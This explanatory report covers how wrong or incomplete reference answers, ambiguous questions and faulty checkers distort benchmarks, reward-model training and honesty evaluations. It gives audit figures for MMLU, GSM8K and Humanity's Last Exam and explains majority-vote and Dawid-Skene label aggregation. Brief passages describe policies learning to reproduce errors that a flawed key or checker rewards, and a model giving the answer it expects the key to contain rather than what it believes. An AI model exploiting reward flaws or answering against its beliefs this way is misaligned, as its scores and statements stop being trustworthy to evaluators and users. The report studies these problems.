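# How errors in reference answers distort reward models and honesty evaluations

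## What a reference answer is and how it can be wrong

A reference answer, or key, is the answer that a dataset treats as correct. For a multiple-choice question it is a letter, for a mathematics problem a number or an expression, and for a photograph a word such as "cat". Developers of AI systems use reference answers both to train their models and to evaluate them, but the answers can be wrong. Exam writers make mistakes, annotators hurry, scanning software misreads digits, and few people recheck a dataset once it is in circulation. Audits, in which experts, models or both re-examine the reference answers, usually find some that are false and occasionally find a great many.

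Machine learning researchers have long called this problem label noise. The theory dates from 1988, when Dana Angluin and Philip Laird worked out what happens to a learner when random errors flip some of the labels. Diochnos (2026) surveys the work that followed in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*. Much of that work assumes simpler errors than the ones people make.

### Three uses of a reference answer

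Reference answers are most familiar from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions for comparing models. A tester gives each question to a model, and a checker, which is a program or a second model, compares the response with the reference answer. The score is the share of responses that match. A wrong reference answer makes the score a less accurate measure of what the model can do, but it doesn't change the model.

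Many tasks, such as writing a letter of condolence, have no single correct answer. For these tasks, developers collect preference pairs, each consisting of two responses to the same prompt and a label marking the better one. The label comes from a rater, usually a person but sometimes a model. Developers use many such pairs to train a reward model, which gives any response a numerical score. They adjust it until the preferred response in a pair tends to score higher than the other. They then train another model, called the policy, by having the reward model score its responses and making the high-scoring kinds more likely. The rater's choice serves as the reference answer here, and a mistaken choice affects the policy indirectly, through what the reward model learned from it.

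Where a key does exist, developers can do without the reward model. Gupta and Joshi (2026) describe the usual method, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in *Checking the Checkers*. The policy writes several responses to one question. A checker extracts the final answer from each, compares it with the key, and gives a reward of one for a match and zero for a mismatch. Training then shifts the policy toward the responses that scored above their group's average. If the key is wrong, a correct response gets zero, a response with the same mistake as the key gets the full reward, and the policy shifts toward the mistake.

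### Four faults under one name

People who complain about label noise or a broken benchmark can mean quite different problems, which need different fixes.

The simplest kind of error is a key error, a reference answer that is false. For *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025) had doctors and other experts review suspicious questions in nine benchmarks. In one clinical question, the answer marked correct was that blood lactate falls during intense exercise, when in fact it rises. In a Thai school exam, text-recognition software had apparently misread the Thai numeral seven as a three, so the correct answer was missing from the options. The equivalent error in preference pairs is a rater choosing the worse response, perhaps because it sounds more confident.

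An incomplete key lists only some of the correct answers. If a question asks for a prime number between 20 and 30 and the key lists only 23, the response 29 is marked wrong. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, found this fault in some problems in a large mathematics dataset. An incomplete key is a milder fault than a false one in one respect, because it does not reward wrong answers.

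Other questions have no single correct answer. *ELT-Bench-Verified* (2026) gives the example of a database column described only as "total amount", which could mean the total before tax, after tax or with shipping. The dataset uses one of these meanings without specifying which. Truong and colleagues mention medical questions that depend on what is "second most common", which varies by place and year. Adding more answers to the key doesn't fix these questions, which have to be reworded or removed. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) describes a similar working rule, which is to correct the answer if only the answer is wrong and remove the item if the question is bad. Preference pairs often have the same problem. If one rater wants a short summary and another wants a thorough one, they can choose opposite responses without either making a mistake.

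Sometimes the question and key are both sound, but the checker rejects a correct response. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a problem about a rope tied around three balls with a fourth resting on top. The key gives the tension in the rope as √6/18 times the weight of a ball. The tested model answered with an equivalent expression, the weight divided by 3√6, and the automatic checker gave it no credit. In an example from Truong and colleagues, a checker accepted $7 but rejected $7.00.

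Checkers also accept incorrect responses. Gupta and Joshi mention language models that, when used as checkers, approved a response consisting of a single colon. Accepting an incorrect response is usually called a false positive, and rejecting a correct one a false negative. Youden's index, or J, combines both kinds of error. It is the rate at which correct responses earn the reward minus the rate at which incorrect responses earn it. J is one for a perfect reward and zero for a reward that carries no information about correctness.

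Researchers classify these faults differently. Ansari and colleagues group false keys and ambiguous questions as "benchmark error", separate from "grader error". Truong and colleagues keep false keys and ambiguous questions separate. Zhu and Kang distinguish wrong annotations from checker errors, which they consider often fixable by engineering, unlike false annotations in bulk. A reported percentage of "wrong labels" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which faults the auditors counted. Readers cannot identify the fault from the score alone, because a correct response loses its point whichever fault is responsible.

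### The structure of errors

Two datasets with the same share of wrong labels can do very different amounts of damage, depending on where the errors fall.

An error is random if, given the true answer, it is independent of the question and of the response. For example, a clerk copying out the answers to true-or-false questions makes random errors if the clerk rolls a die for each question and writes down the opposite answer whenever it shows a six. Knowing what a question is about doesn't help predict whether the clerk flipped the answer.

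The error rate may also depend on the true label, or class. *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise* (2026) points to crowdsourced image labelling, where people confuse similar classes. They might mistake a husky for a wolf far more often than they mistake a poodle for one. If only the true class affects the rate, such errors still count as random under the definition in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026), which requires independence only given the truth. The clerk could use one die for the true statements and another for the false ones, and the individual flips would be no easier to predict.

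Item-dependent noise is error whose probability varies from item to item, even among items with the same true label. For example, doctors misread blurry X-rays more often than clear ones. Errors are usually most likely on hard or ambiguous items, which is a problem because hard items are the ones that separate strong models from each other. The way people build difficult benchmarks can concentrate errors further. If question writers keep only the questions that current models get "wrong", they will keep a question whose answer key is wrong when the models answer it correctly.

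An error is systematic if it depends on some property of the question or the response, so that a model can learn to predict it. Truong and colleagues found errors that depend on the question, in school mathematics problems whose official solutions treat depreciation and percentage growth as linear. An error can also depend on the response, as when a checker rejects correct answers written in one particular notation.

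Systematic error and item-dependent noise overlap a good deal. Errors on blurry X-rays are systematic to the extent that a model can detect the blur. It then matters whether the errors on those items agree with one another. Doctors who are guessing will scatter their mistakes over several diagnoses, and a majority vote may still recover the truth. Doctors who all learned the same wrong rule will make the same mistake, and asking more of them only adds votes for it. (Disagreement among raters is a subject of its own, especially where no single truth exists.)

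The term "not at random" has different meanings in this literature. Diochnos calls item-dependent noise "noisy at random" and reserves "not at random" for errors chosen by an adversary. In Frénay and Verleysen's older scheme, noise that depends on the item's features is "not at random".

The pattern of errors in reference answers can matter more than the error rate, because random errors partly cancel. On a true-or-false benchmark with such errors, every model loses some points it deserved and gains some it did not. This narrows the gap between a strong model and a weak one, but the strong model keeps the higher expected score as long as fewer than half of the reference answers are wrong. Diochnos gives Angluin and Laird's proof. Training on fixed labels works in much the same way. If one label in ten is wrong at random, correct labels still outnumber wrong ones on every recognisable kind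 of question, so the true rule still fits the labels best. But a learner needs more examples to find that rule, and on a small benchmark a narrow lead can disappear by chance.

Predictable errors are different because a model can learn to reproduce them. Suppose the reference answers wrongly use the straight-line method for most of the depreciation problems in a training set. Even if these problems are a tiny fraction of the set, a model that uses the straight-line method whenever depreciation comes up will match the reference answers more often than a model that calculates correctly. Adding more data with the same error reinforces the wrong method.

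In reinforcement learning, the error rate changes during training because the policy's responses change. For example, if a checker wrongly accepts any response containing a certain word, it will produce almost no false positives at first, because hardly any responses contain the word. Once the policy produces the word and is rewarded, it uses the word more often, and the false positives increase. Egashira and colleagues deliberately built checkers with faults of this kind and concluded that the pattern of the errors, not their overall rate, determined how training ended. Predictable errors don't always ruin training, though. If a checker rejects correct answers only when they come in one format, the policy can learn to avoid that format and keep improving.

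### Truthfulness, honesty, accuracy and calibration

In the earlier exercise question, the answer in the key is that blood lactate falls. If a model believes that lactate rises and answers accordingly, the checker marks it wrong. Yet the answer is truthful, because lactate does rise, and honest, because the model asserts what it believes.

This report follows *Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) in judging truthfulness by comparing a statement with the world, and honesty by comparing it with the speaker's belief. In ordinary benchmark use, accuracy is agreement with the answer key. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) uses the word for agreement between a model's belief and the truth, but testers who compute that figure use a reference answer as the truth. On the lactate question, the three notions differ as follows.

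| The model believes lactate | The model answers that it | Truthful? | Honest? | Marked correct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| rises | rises | yes | yes | no |
| rises | falls | no | no | yes |
| falls | falls | no | yes | yes |
| falls | rises | yes | no | no |

When a question has two possible answers and the key is wrong, the false answer earns the point and the true one doesn't. The mark also doesn't show whether the model was honest. A model that knows the physiology but gives the answer it expects the key to contain gets the same point as a model that believes the misconception.

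Researchers disagree about whether models have beliefs at all. Ren and colleagues use a working definition: a model's belief is the answer it gives when nothing pressures it to say otherwise, provided that its answers to related questions are consistent. Evans and colleagues prefer truthfulness as a public standard, partly because they doubt that anyone could establish what an arbitrary system believes. But testing truthfulness requires someone to know what is true, so any error in the answer key carries over into the test. Comparing a model's statements with its beliefs does not, in principle, require a key.

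*Representation Engineering* (2023) divides failures of truthfulness into failures of capability, where the model has not learned the answer, and dishonesty, where it has learned the answer but gives a different one. A model can also get a low mark when it did nothing wrong. *TruthfulQA* (2021), a test built around common misconceptions, counts "I don't know" as truthful. A model that declines every question would therefore get a perfect truthfulness score without giving any useful answers, so the test scores informativeness separately.

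Calibration is the match between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right. If a model says it is ninety per cent sure of each of a thousand answers, about nine hundred of them should be true. Evans and colleagues include good calibration in what they call broad truthfulness, along with not using true statements to mislead. Calibration can only be judged over many answers, and each false key can distort the tally. When the model says it is nearly certain that lactate rises, a tester who trusts the false key records a confident mistake. Enough of these will make a well-calibrated model look overconfident.

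## How often the reference answers in widely used datasets are wrong

Auditors of widely used datasets have objected to anywhere from less than 1% to nearly three-quarters of the questions they examined. Much of that range comes from differences in what they counted as a fault and which questions they examined, so a rate means little without the method behind it.

### MMLU and other established benchmarks

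Massive Multitask Language Understanding, or MMLU, is a multiple-choice test with 14,042 questions in 57 subjects. Students collected the questions from freely available online sources. In *Are We Done with MMLU?* (Gema, Leang and colleagues, 2024), 14 experts re-annotated 5,700 of the questions, 100 chosen at random from each subject. The experts first decided whether the question and options were clear, then whether exactly one option was correct, and finally whether the answer key named that option. They checked the original source when they could find it.

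They estimated that 6.49 per cent of MMLU questions are faulty. The estimate weights each subject by its size. Without weighting, the experts' table comes to 338 faulty questions in 5,700, or 5.9 per cent. (The paper's text also gives a figure of more than 9 per cent, which the table does not support.)

Most of these faults are unclear wording in the question or options (2.91 per cent of MMLU questions) or more than one correct option (1.54 per cent). The key is false in about 2 per cent of questions, either because it names the wrong option (1.42 per cent) or because no option is correct (0.62 per cent).

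The worst subject is virology, where the experts found fault with 57 of the 100 sampled questions and the answer key was wrong for 33. Many of those 33 are fairly simple, such as choosing the description of a pandemic. Gema and colleagues suspect that the answers got scrambled when someone extracted the questions from a textbook. Virology has only 166 questions, so it hardly affects the overall rate. Professional law, with 1,534 questions, affects it much more. Of the 100 law questions sampled, 18 were faulty, mostly because more than one option was correct. On those figures, law accounts for about 30 per cent of the faulty questions in MMLU.

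For *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, a team at MIT took questions from fifteen benchmarks that leading models had nearly mastered and gave each question to several models. The team inspected by hand every question that at least one model missed, corrected or removed the faulty ones, and called the cleaned sets "platinum" benchmarks. This procedure cannot catch a faulty question if every model's answer matches the key, so the resulting error rates are lower bounds.

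GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems, is the best known of the fifteen. The paper's text gives the share of faulty questions as 5 per cent, a figure that others have repeated, but its table lists 26 badly written questions and one false key in a sample of 300, which is 9 per cent. Truong and colleagues, working from the MIT team's annotations of a larger part of GSM8K, count 88 invalid questions in 997, also about 9 per cent. The higher figure is therefore the better one, though almost none of the faults are false keys. A typical bad question begins with ten cattle stalls and later refers to twenty.

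Error rates in the other sets vary widely. The MIT team found two bad questions among 270 in high school mathematics, but faults in 19 to 36 per cent of the questions in three reading-comprehension sets. Questions about a passage often have many acceptable answers, and the answer key rarely lists them all. One of the sets also includes questions written to be unanswerable, and some of these make no sense. For example, a crowd worker changed one word of an ordinary question to produce "What isn't the gender income inequality in Bahrain?"

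When models miss few questions, even a modest number of faulty questions can explain most of the misses. The MIT team compared models' errors before and after the cleaning, and in eight of fourteen sets attributed more than half of the errors to the benchmark. The share of errors was 48 per cent for GSM8K and 5 per cent for high school mathematics. The shares of faulty questions are much smaller. After the cleaning, models still failed some easy questions, and people had been dismissing these real failures as label noise.

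Truong and colleagues chose questions by a different method, collecting responses from 40 to 91 models on each of nine benchmarks and looking for questions whose results fitted badly with the rest, such as those that otherwise strong models tended to miss. Reviewers read the 50 most suspicious questions in each benchmark. Two licensed medical professionals reviewed the medical sets, a psychologist who specialises in mathematics assessment reviewed the mathematics, and a native speaker reviewed a set of Thai exams. In the benchmark where the method worked best, 84 per cent of the 50 questions were faulty.

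That figure measures how well the method finds faulty questions, not the benchmark's error rate. In a benchmark of 1,000 questions, 42 faulty ones would be only about 4 per cent. Separately, Truong and colleagues reviewed the first 100 questions of GSM8K and judged about 30 invalid. Of these, one had a wrong reference answer, one was ambiguous, and in the rest the automatic checker had rejected correct responses.

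### Humanity's Last Exam

By 2025 leading models scored above 90 per cent on MMLU, and *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) offered a much harder test. It has 2,500 questions from nearly 1,000 contributors. The contributors, most of them academics or people with graduate degrees, competed for $500,000 in prizes. Testers and journalists cite the test's scores widely, and it has had more audits than most benchmarks.

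*A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026) describes how the exam's organisers, the nonprofit Center for AI Safety and the data-labelling company Scale AI, chose the questions. They first tested each contributor's question on several leading models and sent it to human reviewers only if the models failed it. About 70,000 attempts yielded 13,000 questions that the models failed. Reviewers and organisers narrowed these to 6,000 candidates and then to the public 2,500, plus a private set. The reviewers had graduate degrees in their fields, but their instructions did not require them to verify a question's full rationale if that would take more than five minutes.

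After publication, the organisers ran a bug bounty for readers to report errors. According to Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), they removed every error that readers had correctly flagged and finalised the dataset in April 2025. Later audits therefore concern errors that both expert review and the bug bounty had missed.

FutureHouse, a company that builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, noticed problems when it tested an agent on the chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam. Its July 2025 audit used both human experts and the company's own research tools. The forum post *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers* (2025) quotes the main finding that peer-reviewed literature directly conflicted with the answers to 29 per cent (± 3.7 points) of the text-only questions in these subjects.

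One of these questions asks for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002, as a share of all terrestrial matter. The reference answer is oganesson, an artificial element, and laboratories have made only five atoms of it. FutureHouse objected that oganesson is probably a solid, that some chemists doubt it is noble, and that papers on terrestrial gases leave it out.

FutureHouse has a weaker case against another reference answer, that adult snakeflies feed on nectar. It found no good source for this but conceded that an obscure one might exist. A literature search can show that an answer is unsupported without showing that it is false. The Decoder's headline, *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, continues "or misleading", and "wrong or misleading" is closer to what the audit established.

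The dataset's makers, Phan and colleagues, replied in a September 2025 revision of their paper. They had experts re-review a set of biology, chemistry and health questions, and reported that the experts disagreed with about 18 per cent of the answers. They considered this normal for difficult material, since physicians often disagree about complex cases. They added that the rate would rise to 25 per cent if one dissenting expert were enough to flag a question, which they thought was close to FutureHouse's rule.

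So the dispute is mostly about how many experts have to object before a question counts as faulty. Disagreement among experts counts against a question, because the organisers had told reviewers to accept only questions with an "objectively correct, univocal answer", but it doesn't prove that the reference answer is false.

A review of physics questions found a lower error rate using a stricter definition of error. Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, used the exam only as a source of problems for an experiment on monitoring AI reasoning. They took the text-only physics questions with exact answers, dropped those that only tested recall, and read the remaining 99 closely. The reference answer was incorrect or physically impossible in 16 of them. Because the sample is small, the true rate for such questions could plausibly be anywhere from 10 to 25 per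 cent. The researchers also found questions with more than one defensible answer. For example, a problem about metal fatigue depends on a maximum number of load cycles that the question doesn't state. The reference answer assumes ten million, but one million is equally standard.

The most thorough audit is *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), from Alibaba and its Qwen model team. Outside experts judged the question, answer and rationale of all 2,500 items, and several models attempted each question eight times to show where their answers conflicted with the key. In-house experts then decided on each item, and only 668 passed unchanged. Two independent teams proposed repairs for the items that seemed fixable, and the in-house experts chose or combined these, producing 1,143 revised items. The other 689 remained uncertain.

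The 73 per cent figure overstates how much of the exam is wrong. Many of the 1,143 revisions corrected only the rationale, which plays no part in scoring. The uncertain items include questions that the auditors lacked the expertise to settle. They attempted repairs only in mathematics, physics, chemistry, biomedicine and computer science, although engineering, the humanities and other subjects make up 22 per cent of the exam. They also passed a question only if it was shown to be sound.

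The effect on scores better indicates how many questions or keys the auditors changed. Zhai and colleagues tested models on the text-only questions before and after the revision. They name eight models and give the average gain as 7 to 10 percentage points, but their table lists only seven, with gains of 7.8 to 11.5 points. On the items whose question or key they revised, the gains were 30 to 40 points.

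If unchanged items contribute nothing to the gain, the revised items' share of the exam equals the overall gain divided by the gain on those items. For GPT-5.2, this is 9.95 divided by 38.04, or 26 per cent. The result is the same for four of the other models, and 24 and 29 per cent for the remaining two. So the auditors seem to have changed the question or the key in about a quarter of the text-only items. Some of these changes only fixed notation, so revised items with false keys make up a smaller share, but some of the uncertain items may have false keys too.

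These gains probably overstate the harm the original errors did. Models proposed some of the repairs, and one prompt asked a model to choose among candidate corrections. Experts made the final decisions, but any bias toward the models' own answers would raise the models' scores on the new answer keys.

Some corrections are also debatable. One question is about speculative decoding, in which one model drafts text and another accepts or rejects it. The task is to say how often the second model accepts the draft when both are the same model. The old reference answer was "less than 1", because rounding differs slightly between operations on real hardware. The new answer is exactly 1, which is right in theory.

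### Difficulty and selection

These results seem to support the common claim that harder benchmarks contain more errors. Humanity's Last Exam is far harder than MMLU, and its error rates are several times higher. Its rates are also well above the 3.3 per cent average that Northcutt and colleagues reported for ten older test sets.

Within a single audit, where the method stays the same, harder questions aren't consistently more likely to be faulty. In MMLU, Gema and colleagues found one faulty question in 100 in college mathematics and none in college physics, but 12 in "human aging" and 10 in the miscellaneous category. College chemistry had 25, partly because someone had split multi-line questions in the wrong places. The MIT team found more faults in school word problems than in high school mathematics. In these sets, where a question came from and how carefully someone copied it seem to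 affect the error rate more than how hard it is.

Gema and colleagues found that leading models score higher in subjects with fewer wrong reference answers. This doesn't show that harder subjects have more such errors, because a wrong reference answer lowers models' scores even on an easy question, and so makes the subject look harder.

Humanity's Last Exam differs from the older sets in another way: its organisers kept only questions that models failed. Suppose that contributors submit 1,000 questions, of which 50 have false keys, and that models correctly answer 80 per cent of the other 950. The filter removes the 760 questions they solve and keeps 190. It also keeps all 50 with false keys, as long as the models' answers never match those keys. The result is 240 questions, of which 21 per cent have false keys, up from 5 per cent. In general, if a share *e* of the submissions have false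 keys and models fail a share *p* of the rest, the share of false keys after filtering is

*e* / (*e* + (1 − *e*)*p*).

As models improve, *p* falls and false keys make up a larger share of the questions that survive the filter. If the models in the example solved 95 per cent of the sound questions, half of the surviving questions would have false keys. The filter also tends to keep ambiguous questions, because models that read a question differently from its writer fail to match the key.

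For the actual exam, 13,000 of about 70,000 attempts (19 per cent) passed the filter. That pass rate could have multiplied the share of wrong answer keys by as much as five, so an initial 4 per cent could have become about 20 per cent before human review. The real multiplier is uncertain. Models sometimes share a question writer's misconception, and the filter then removes the question, which lowers the multiplier. But contributors could revise a question that models had solved and try again, and a revision that introduced a mistake was likely to make the models fail, which raises it.

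Difficulty is another possible cause besides the filter. Hard questions are harder to write correctly, and a reviewer with five minutes will miss more of the mistakes in them. Checking the submissions that models solved would separate the two explanations directly, but none of these audits did so. The rescoring by Zhai and colleagues offers some indirect evidence. After the repairs, all seven models scored higher on the repaired questions than on the exam as a whole, by 14 points for Grok 4.1 but by less than one for Gemini 3 Pro. If the writers had made mistakes because these questions were exceptionally hard, the questions should have remained hard for models. It seems more likely that many were ordinary questions that got into the exam because the key was wrong. This evidence is weaker because the models took part in the repairs.

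### Comparing the rates

The error rate for GSM8K depends heavily on what counts as an error. In a sample of 300 questions, one reference answer (0.3 per cent) was false. Including badly written questions raises the rate to 9 per cent. Including correct responses that the checker rejected gives about 30 per cent, on a different sample. All three figures can be right, but only the first measures how often the reference answer is false.

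How widely an error rate applies depends on which questions were checked. Gema and colleagues sampled at random, so their result applies to MMLU as a whole, although 100 questions give only a rough figure for any one subject. The physics rate applies to problems that need several steps of reasoning and may not hold for the recall questions that Yeadon and colleagues left out.

Auditors also make mistakes. The MIT team and Gema and colleagues both examined the same 100 questions from the high school mathematics section of MMLU. They differed on one, where an expert working for Gema and colleagues had marked a correct reference answer as wrong. Gema and colleagues list one wrong reference answer in that subject, so this mistake may account for the subject's entire error rate. Experts disagree more often in subjects with less clear-cut answers. When three annotators judged whether the same questions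 were faulty, their Cohen's kappa (where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement) was 1.0 in formal logic but 0.64 in human sexuality.

| Dataset and audit | Fault counted | How the auditors chose questions | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, Gema and colleagues | Unclear wording, several correct options, or a false key | At random, 100 per subject | 6.49% (false keys about 2%) |
| MMLU virology, Gema and colleagues | The same | At random, 100 of 166 | 57% (wrong option in the key 33%) |
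| GSM8K, *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* | Badly written question or false key | Those in a sample of 300 that some model missed | At least 9% (false keys 0.3%) |
| GSM8K, Truong and colleagues | The same, plus correct responses rejected by the checker | First 100 | About 30% |
| Nine benchmarks, Truong and colleagues | The same | The 50 most suspicious in each | Up to 84% of those inspected; not an error rate |
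| Humanity's Last Exam, chemistry and biology, FutureHouse | Answer conflicts with published research | Text-only questions | 29% ± 3.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, biology, chemistry and health, Phan and colleagues | Experts disagree with the answer | A targeted subset | About 18% (25% if one dissenter is enough) |
| Humanity's Last Exam, physics, Yeadon and colleagues | Incorrect or unphysical answer | 99 text-only problems with exact answers and several steps | 16% |
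| Humanity's Last Exam, all subjects, Zhai and colleagues | Fault in the question, key or rationale | All 2,500 | 46% revised, 28% uncertain (question or key changed in roughly 26% of text-only items, as inferred from the score gains) |

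## Inferring the right answer from raters who disagree

When there is no answer key, the usual approach is to ask several raters and combine their answers, most simply by majority vote. If five people answer a yes-or-no question independently and each is right 70 per cent of the time, the majority is right 83.7 per cent of the time. With eleven people, the majority is right 92.2 per cent of the time. The French mathematician Condorcet argued in 1785 that the majority's accuracy approaches certainty as the group grows, if the voters are independent and each is right more than half the time.

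A majority vote gives every rater the same weight, so less accurate raters can outvote a better one. Suppose a specialist who is right 95 per cent of the time works with two novices who are right 60 per cent of the time. The majority of the three is right only 81.6 per cent of the time, so it would be better to ignore the novices. But without an answer key, the people running the project don't know which rater is the specialist.

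### The Dawid-Skene model

The standard solution comes from medical statistics. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) showed how to estimate each rater's error rates from patient records when the patient's true response is unknown. Most later methods for combining labels are variations on this method.

In their model, each item has one true label, which nobody observes. Each rater has a confusion matrix, a table of the probability of each answer for each true label. For example, a doctor reading chest X-rays might say "pneumonia" for 90 per cent of the patients who have it and for 20 per cent of those who don't. When this doctor says "pneumonia", the odds of pneumonia rise by a factor of 4.5 (90 divided by 20). When the doctor says "clear", they fall by a factor of eight (80 divided by 10). If a doctor says "pneumonia" for every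 patient, the factor is one and the answer doesn't change the odds.

The model's key assumption is conditional independence, which means that once the true label is known, one rater's answer gives no further information about another's. The model also uses one confusion matrix per rater for the whole dataset, so it can't account for some X-rays being blurrier than others. *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) calls the model a "simplified version of reality" but notes that it has been widely used since 1979.

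If the confusion matrices are known, Bayes' rule gives the probability of each label. Suppose the specialist says yes, both novices say no, and the two answers were equally likely beforehand. The specialist's vote multiplies the odds of yes by 0.95/0.05, or 19. Each novice's vote multiplies them by 0.40/0.60, or two-thirds. The odds come to about 8.4 to 1, so the probability of yes is 89 per cent, although the majority said no.

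The same calculation can be written as a weighted vote. Bonald and Combes (2016), in *A Minimax Optimal Algorithm for Crowdsourcing*, prove that for yes-or-no questions the best weight for a rater who is right with probability *p* is the logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*). This weight is 2.94 for the specialist and 0.41 for a novice, so it takes eight novices to outvote one specialist.

In practice the confusion matrices are unknown too. Either the matrices or the true labels would be easy to work out if the other were known. The expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm starts from a guess at the labels, often the share of votes for each one, and alternates between estimating the matrices and estimating the labels. We write *w*(*l*) for the share of items whose true label is *l*, *C*ᵢ(*l*, *c*) for the probability that rater *i* answers *c* when the truth is *l*, and *x*ᵢⱼ for rater *i*'s answer on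 item *j*.

The E-step computes the probability that item *j* has label *l*, given the current matrices:

*q*ⱼ(*l*) = *w*(*l*) ∏ᵢ *C*ᵢ(*l*, *x*ᵢⱼ) / Σₖ *w*(*k*) ∏ᵢ *C*ᵢ(*k*, *x*ᵢⱼ)

The M-step re-estimates the matrices, using those probabilities as fractional labels:

*C*ᵢ(*l*, *c*) = (sum of *q*ⱼ(*l*) over the items that rater *i* labelled *c*) / (sum of *q*ⱼ(*l*) over all the items that rater *i* labelled)

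It also sets *w*(*l*) to the average of *q*ⱼ(*l*) over all items. For example, if the probabilities of "yes" on one rater's items add up to 40, and 36 of that comes from items where the rater said yes, the rater's estimated chance of answering yes when the right answer is yes is 36/40, or 0.9. The two steps repeat until the numbers stop changing.

Dawid and Skene called the algorithm "slow but sure". It is slow in the example because the first round scores raters against the majority vote, which the novices helped to form. That round puts the specialist's accuracy at 83 per cent and each novice's at 76 per cent. With enough items, later rounds gradually move these estimates towards 95 and 60 per cent.

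Each round of expectation-maximization (EM) improves the fit to the data, but Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2014) point out in *Spectral Methods meet EM* that the algorithm can stop at a solution that is better than nearby ones but not the best overall. To find a better starting point, they split the raters into three groups and estimate each group's average confusion matrix from the way the groups' answers coincide. A single round of EM from that start is enough to come close to the best achievable error rate.

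### Reliability without an answer key

Raters' accuracy can be estimated without known correct answers from how often they agree, because two accurate raters agree more often than two inaccurate ones.

Bonald and Combes give a formula for the simplest case, in which yes and no are equally common and each rater is equally accurate on both. Let a rater's reliability θ be twice the accuracy minus one, so that it is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfection. If two raters err independently, their agreement rate, rescaled in the same way, equals the product of their reliabilities. For any three raters, then,

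θ₁² = *A*₁₂ × *A*₁₃ / *A*₂₃

where *A*₁₂ is the rescaled agreement between raters 1 and 2. The specialist agrees with each novice on 59 per cent of questions, and the novices agree with each other on 52 per cent. The rescaled figures are 0.18, 0.18 and 0.04, which gives θ₁² = 0.81, a reliability of 0.9 and an accuracy of 95 per cent. Nobody needed to know a single answer.

The estimate is fragile when raters are weak. If the novices agreed on 51 per cent of questions instead of 52, the formula would give θ₁² = 1.62, which is impossible. A sampling error of one percentage point is ordinary even with 2,500 questions. Bonald and Combes prove that no method can avoid this problem entirely. Their lower bound on the number of questions needed grows roughly as the inverse fourth power of the informative raters' reliability.

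Sometimes even unlimited data cannot determine the raters' accuracies, because two different sets of accuracies predict the same answers. Statisticians then call the model non-identifiable. With only two informative raters, the data determine just the product of their reliabilities. An agreement rate of 59 per cent fits accuracies of 95 and 60 per cent as well as it fits 72.5 and 70 per cent. At least three informative raters are necessary. *Identifiability of parameters in latent structure models with many observed variables* (2008) extends this to more than two labels, using a theorem by Joseph Kruskal. Three conditionally independent answers per item are generally enough, but only "up to label swapping".

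Label swapping means that the data look the same if every true label is reversed and every rater's accuracy is subtracted from 100 per cent. Raters who are right 95, 60 and 60 per cent of the time produce the same pattern of agreement as raters who are right 5, 40 and 40 per cent of the time. Choosing between the two requires an assumption from outside the data. Bonald and Combes assume that the raters are better than chance on average. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026), which applies a Dawid-Skene model to language models acting as judges, chooses the set of labels that agrees better with the majority vote. Dawid-Skene can therefore differ from the majority on particular items, but it still relies on the majority being right overall.

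### Hard items and learned classifiers

Real items differ in difficulty. Whitehill and colleagues (2009), in *Whose Vote Should Count More*, added this to a model called GLAD. It is related to item response theory, which test designers use to estimate ability and difficulty together, and which auditors also use to find wrong keys. In GLAD, rater *i* labels item *j* correctly with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−αᵢβⱼ))

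where αᵢ is the rater's ability and βⱼ is a positive number that is larger for easier items. A rater with ability 2 is right 88 per cent of the time when β is 1, but only 55 per cent of the time when β is 0.1. EM estimates the abilities, the difficulties and the labels together. A rater then loses little credit for missing an item that nearly everyone found hard.

As β approaches zero, a competent rater's accuracy falls towards 50 per cent but never below it. GLAD therefore allows for questions on which competent raters guess, but not for questions that mislead them. If most competent raters give the same wrong answer, GLAD will treat the question as easy and that answer as correct. The extra parameters also complicate the theory. *Crowdsourcing via Annotator Co-occurrence Imputation and Provable Symmetric Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (2021) notes that it is unclear when models with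 item difficulty and rater ability are identifiable.

Raykar and colleagues (2010) used the content of the items as well as the votes in *Learning from Crowds*. They trained a classifier, such as one that predicts from an image whether a tumour is malignant, while estimating the raters' accuracies. The classifier's prediction replaces the fixed share *w* in the E-step, and the M-step retrains the classifier on the resulting probabilities. In the earlier example, the votes alone made yes 89 per cent likely. If the classifier puts the chance of yes at 20 per cent for that image, the combined probability falls to 68 per cent.

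The classifier helps most when each item has only one or two raters, because it carries over information from similar items. But if raters systematically mislabel a recognisable kind of image, the classifier learns the mistake too, and its predictions add weight to the wrong label.

### When raters make the same mistake

Condorcet's result reverses if raters are wrong more often than right, so adding raters makes the majority less accurate. Suppose a common misconception gives each rater only a 40 per cent chance of answering a question correctly. The majority of five raters is then right 31.7 per cent of the time, and the majority of eleven is right 24.7 per cent of the time, even though the raters are independent. They may also be good raters on most other questions, so a high average accuracy doesn't make their majority reliable on this one.

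Raters can also fail to be independent, for instance because they copy each other or learned from the same textbook. If *k* raters' errors have an average pairwise correlation of ρ, their average has the same variance as the average of

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)ρ)

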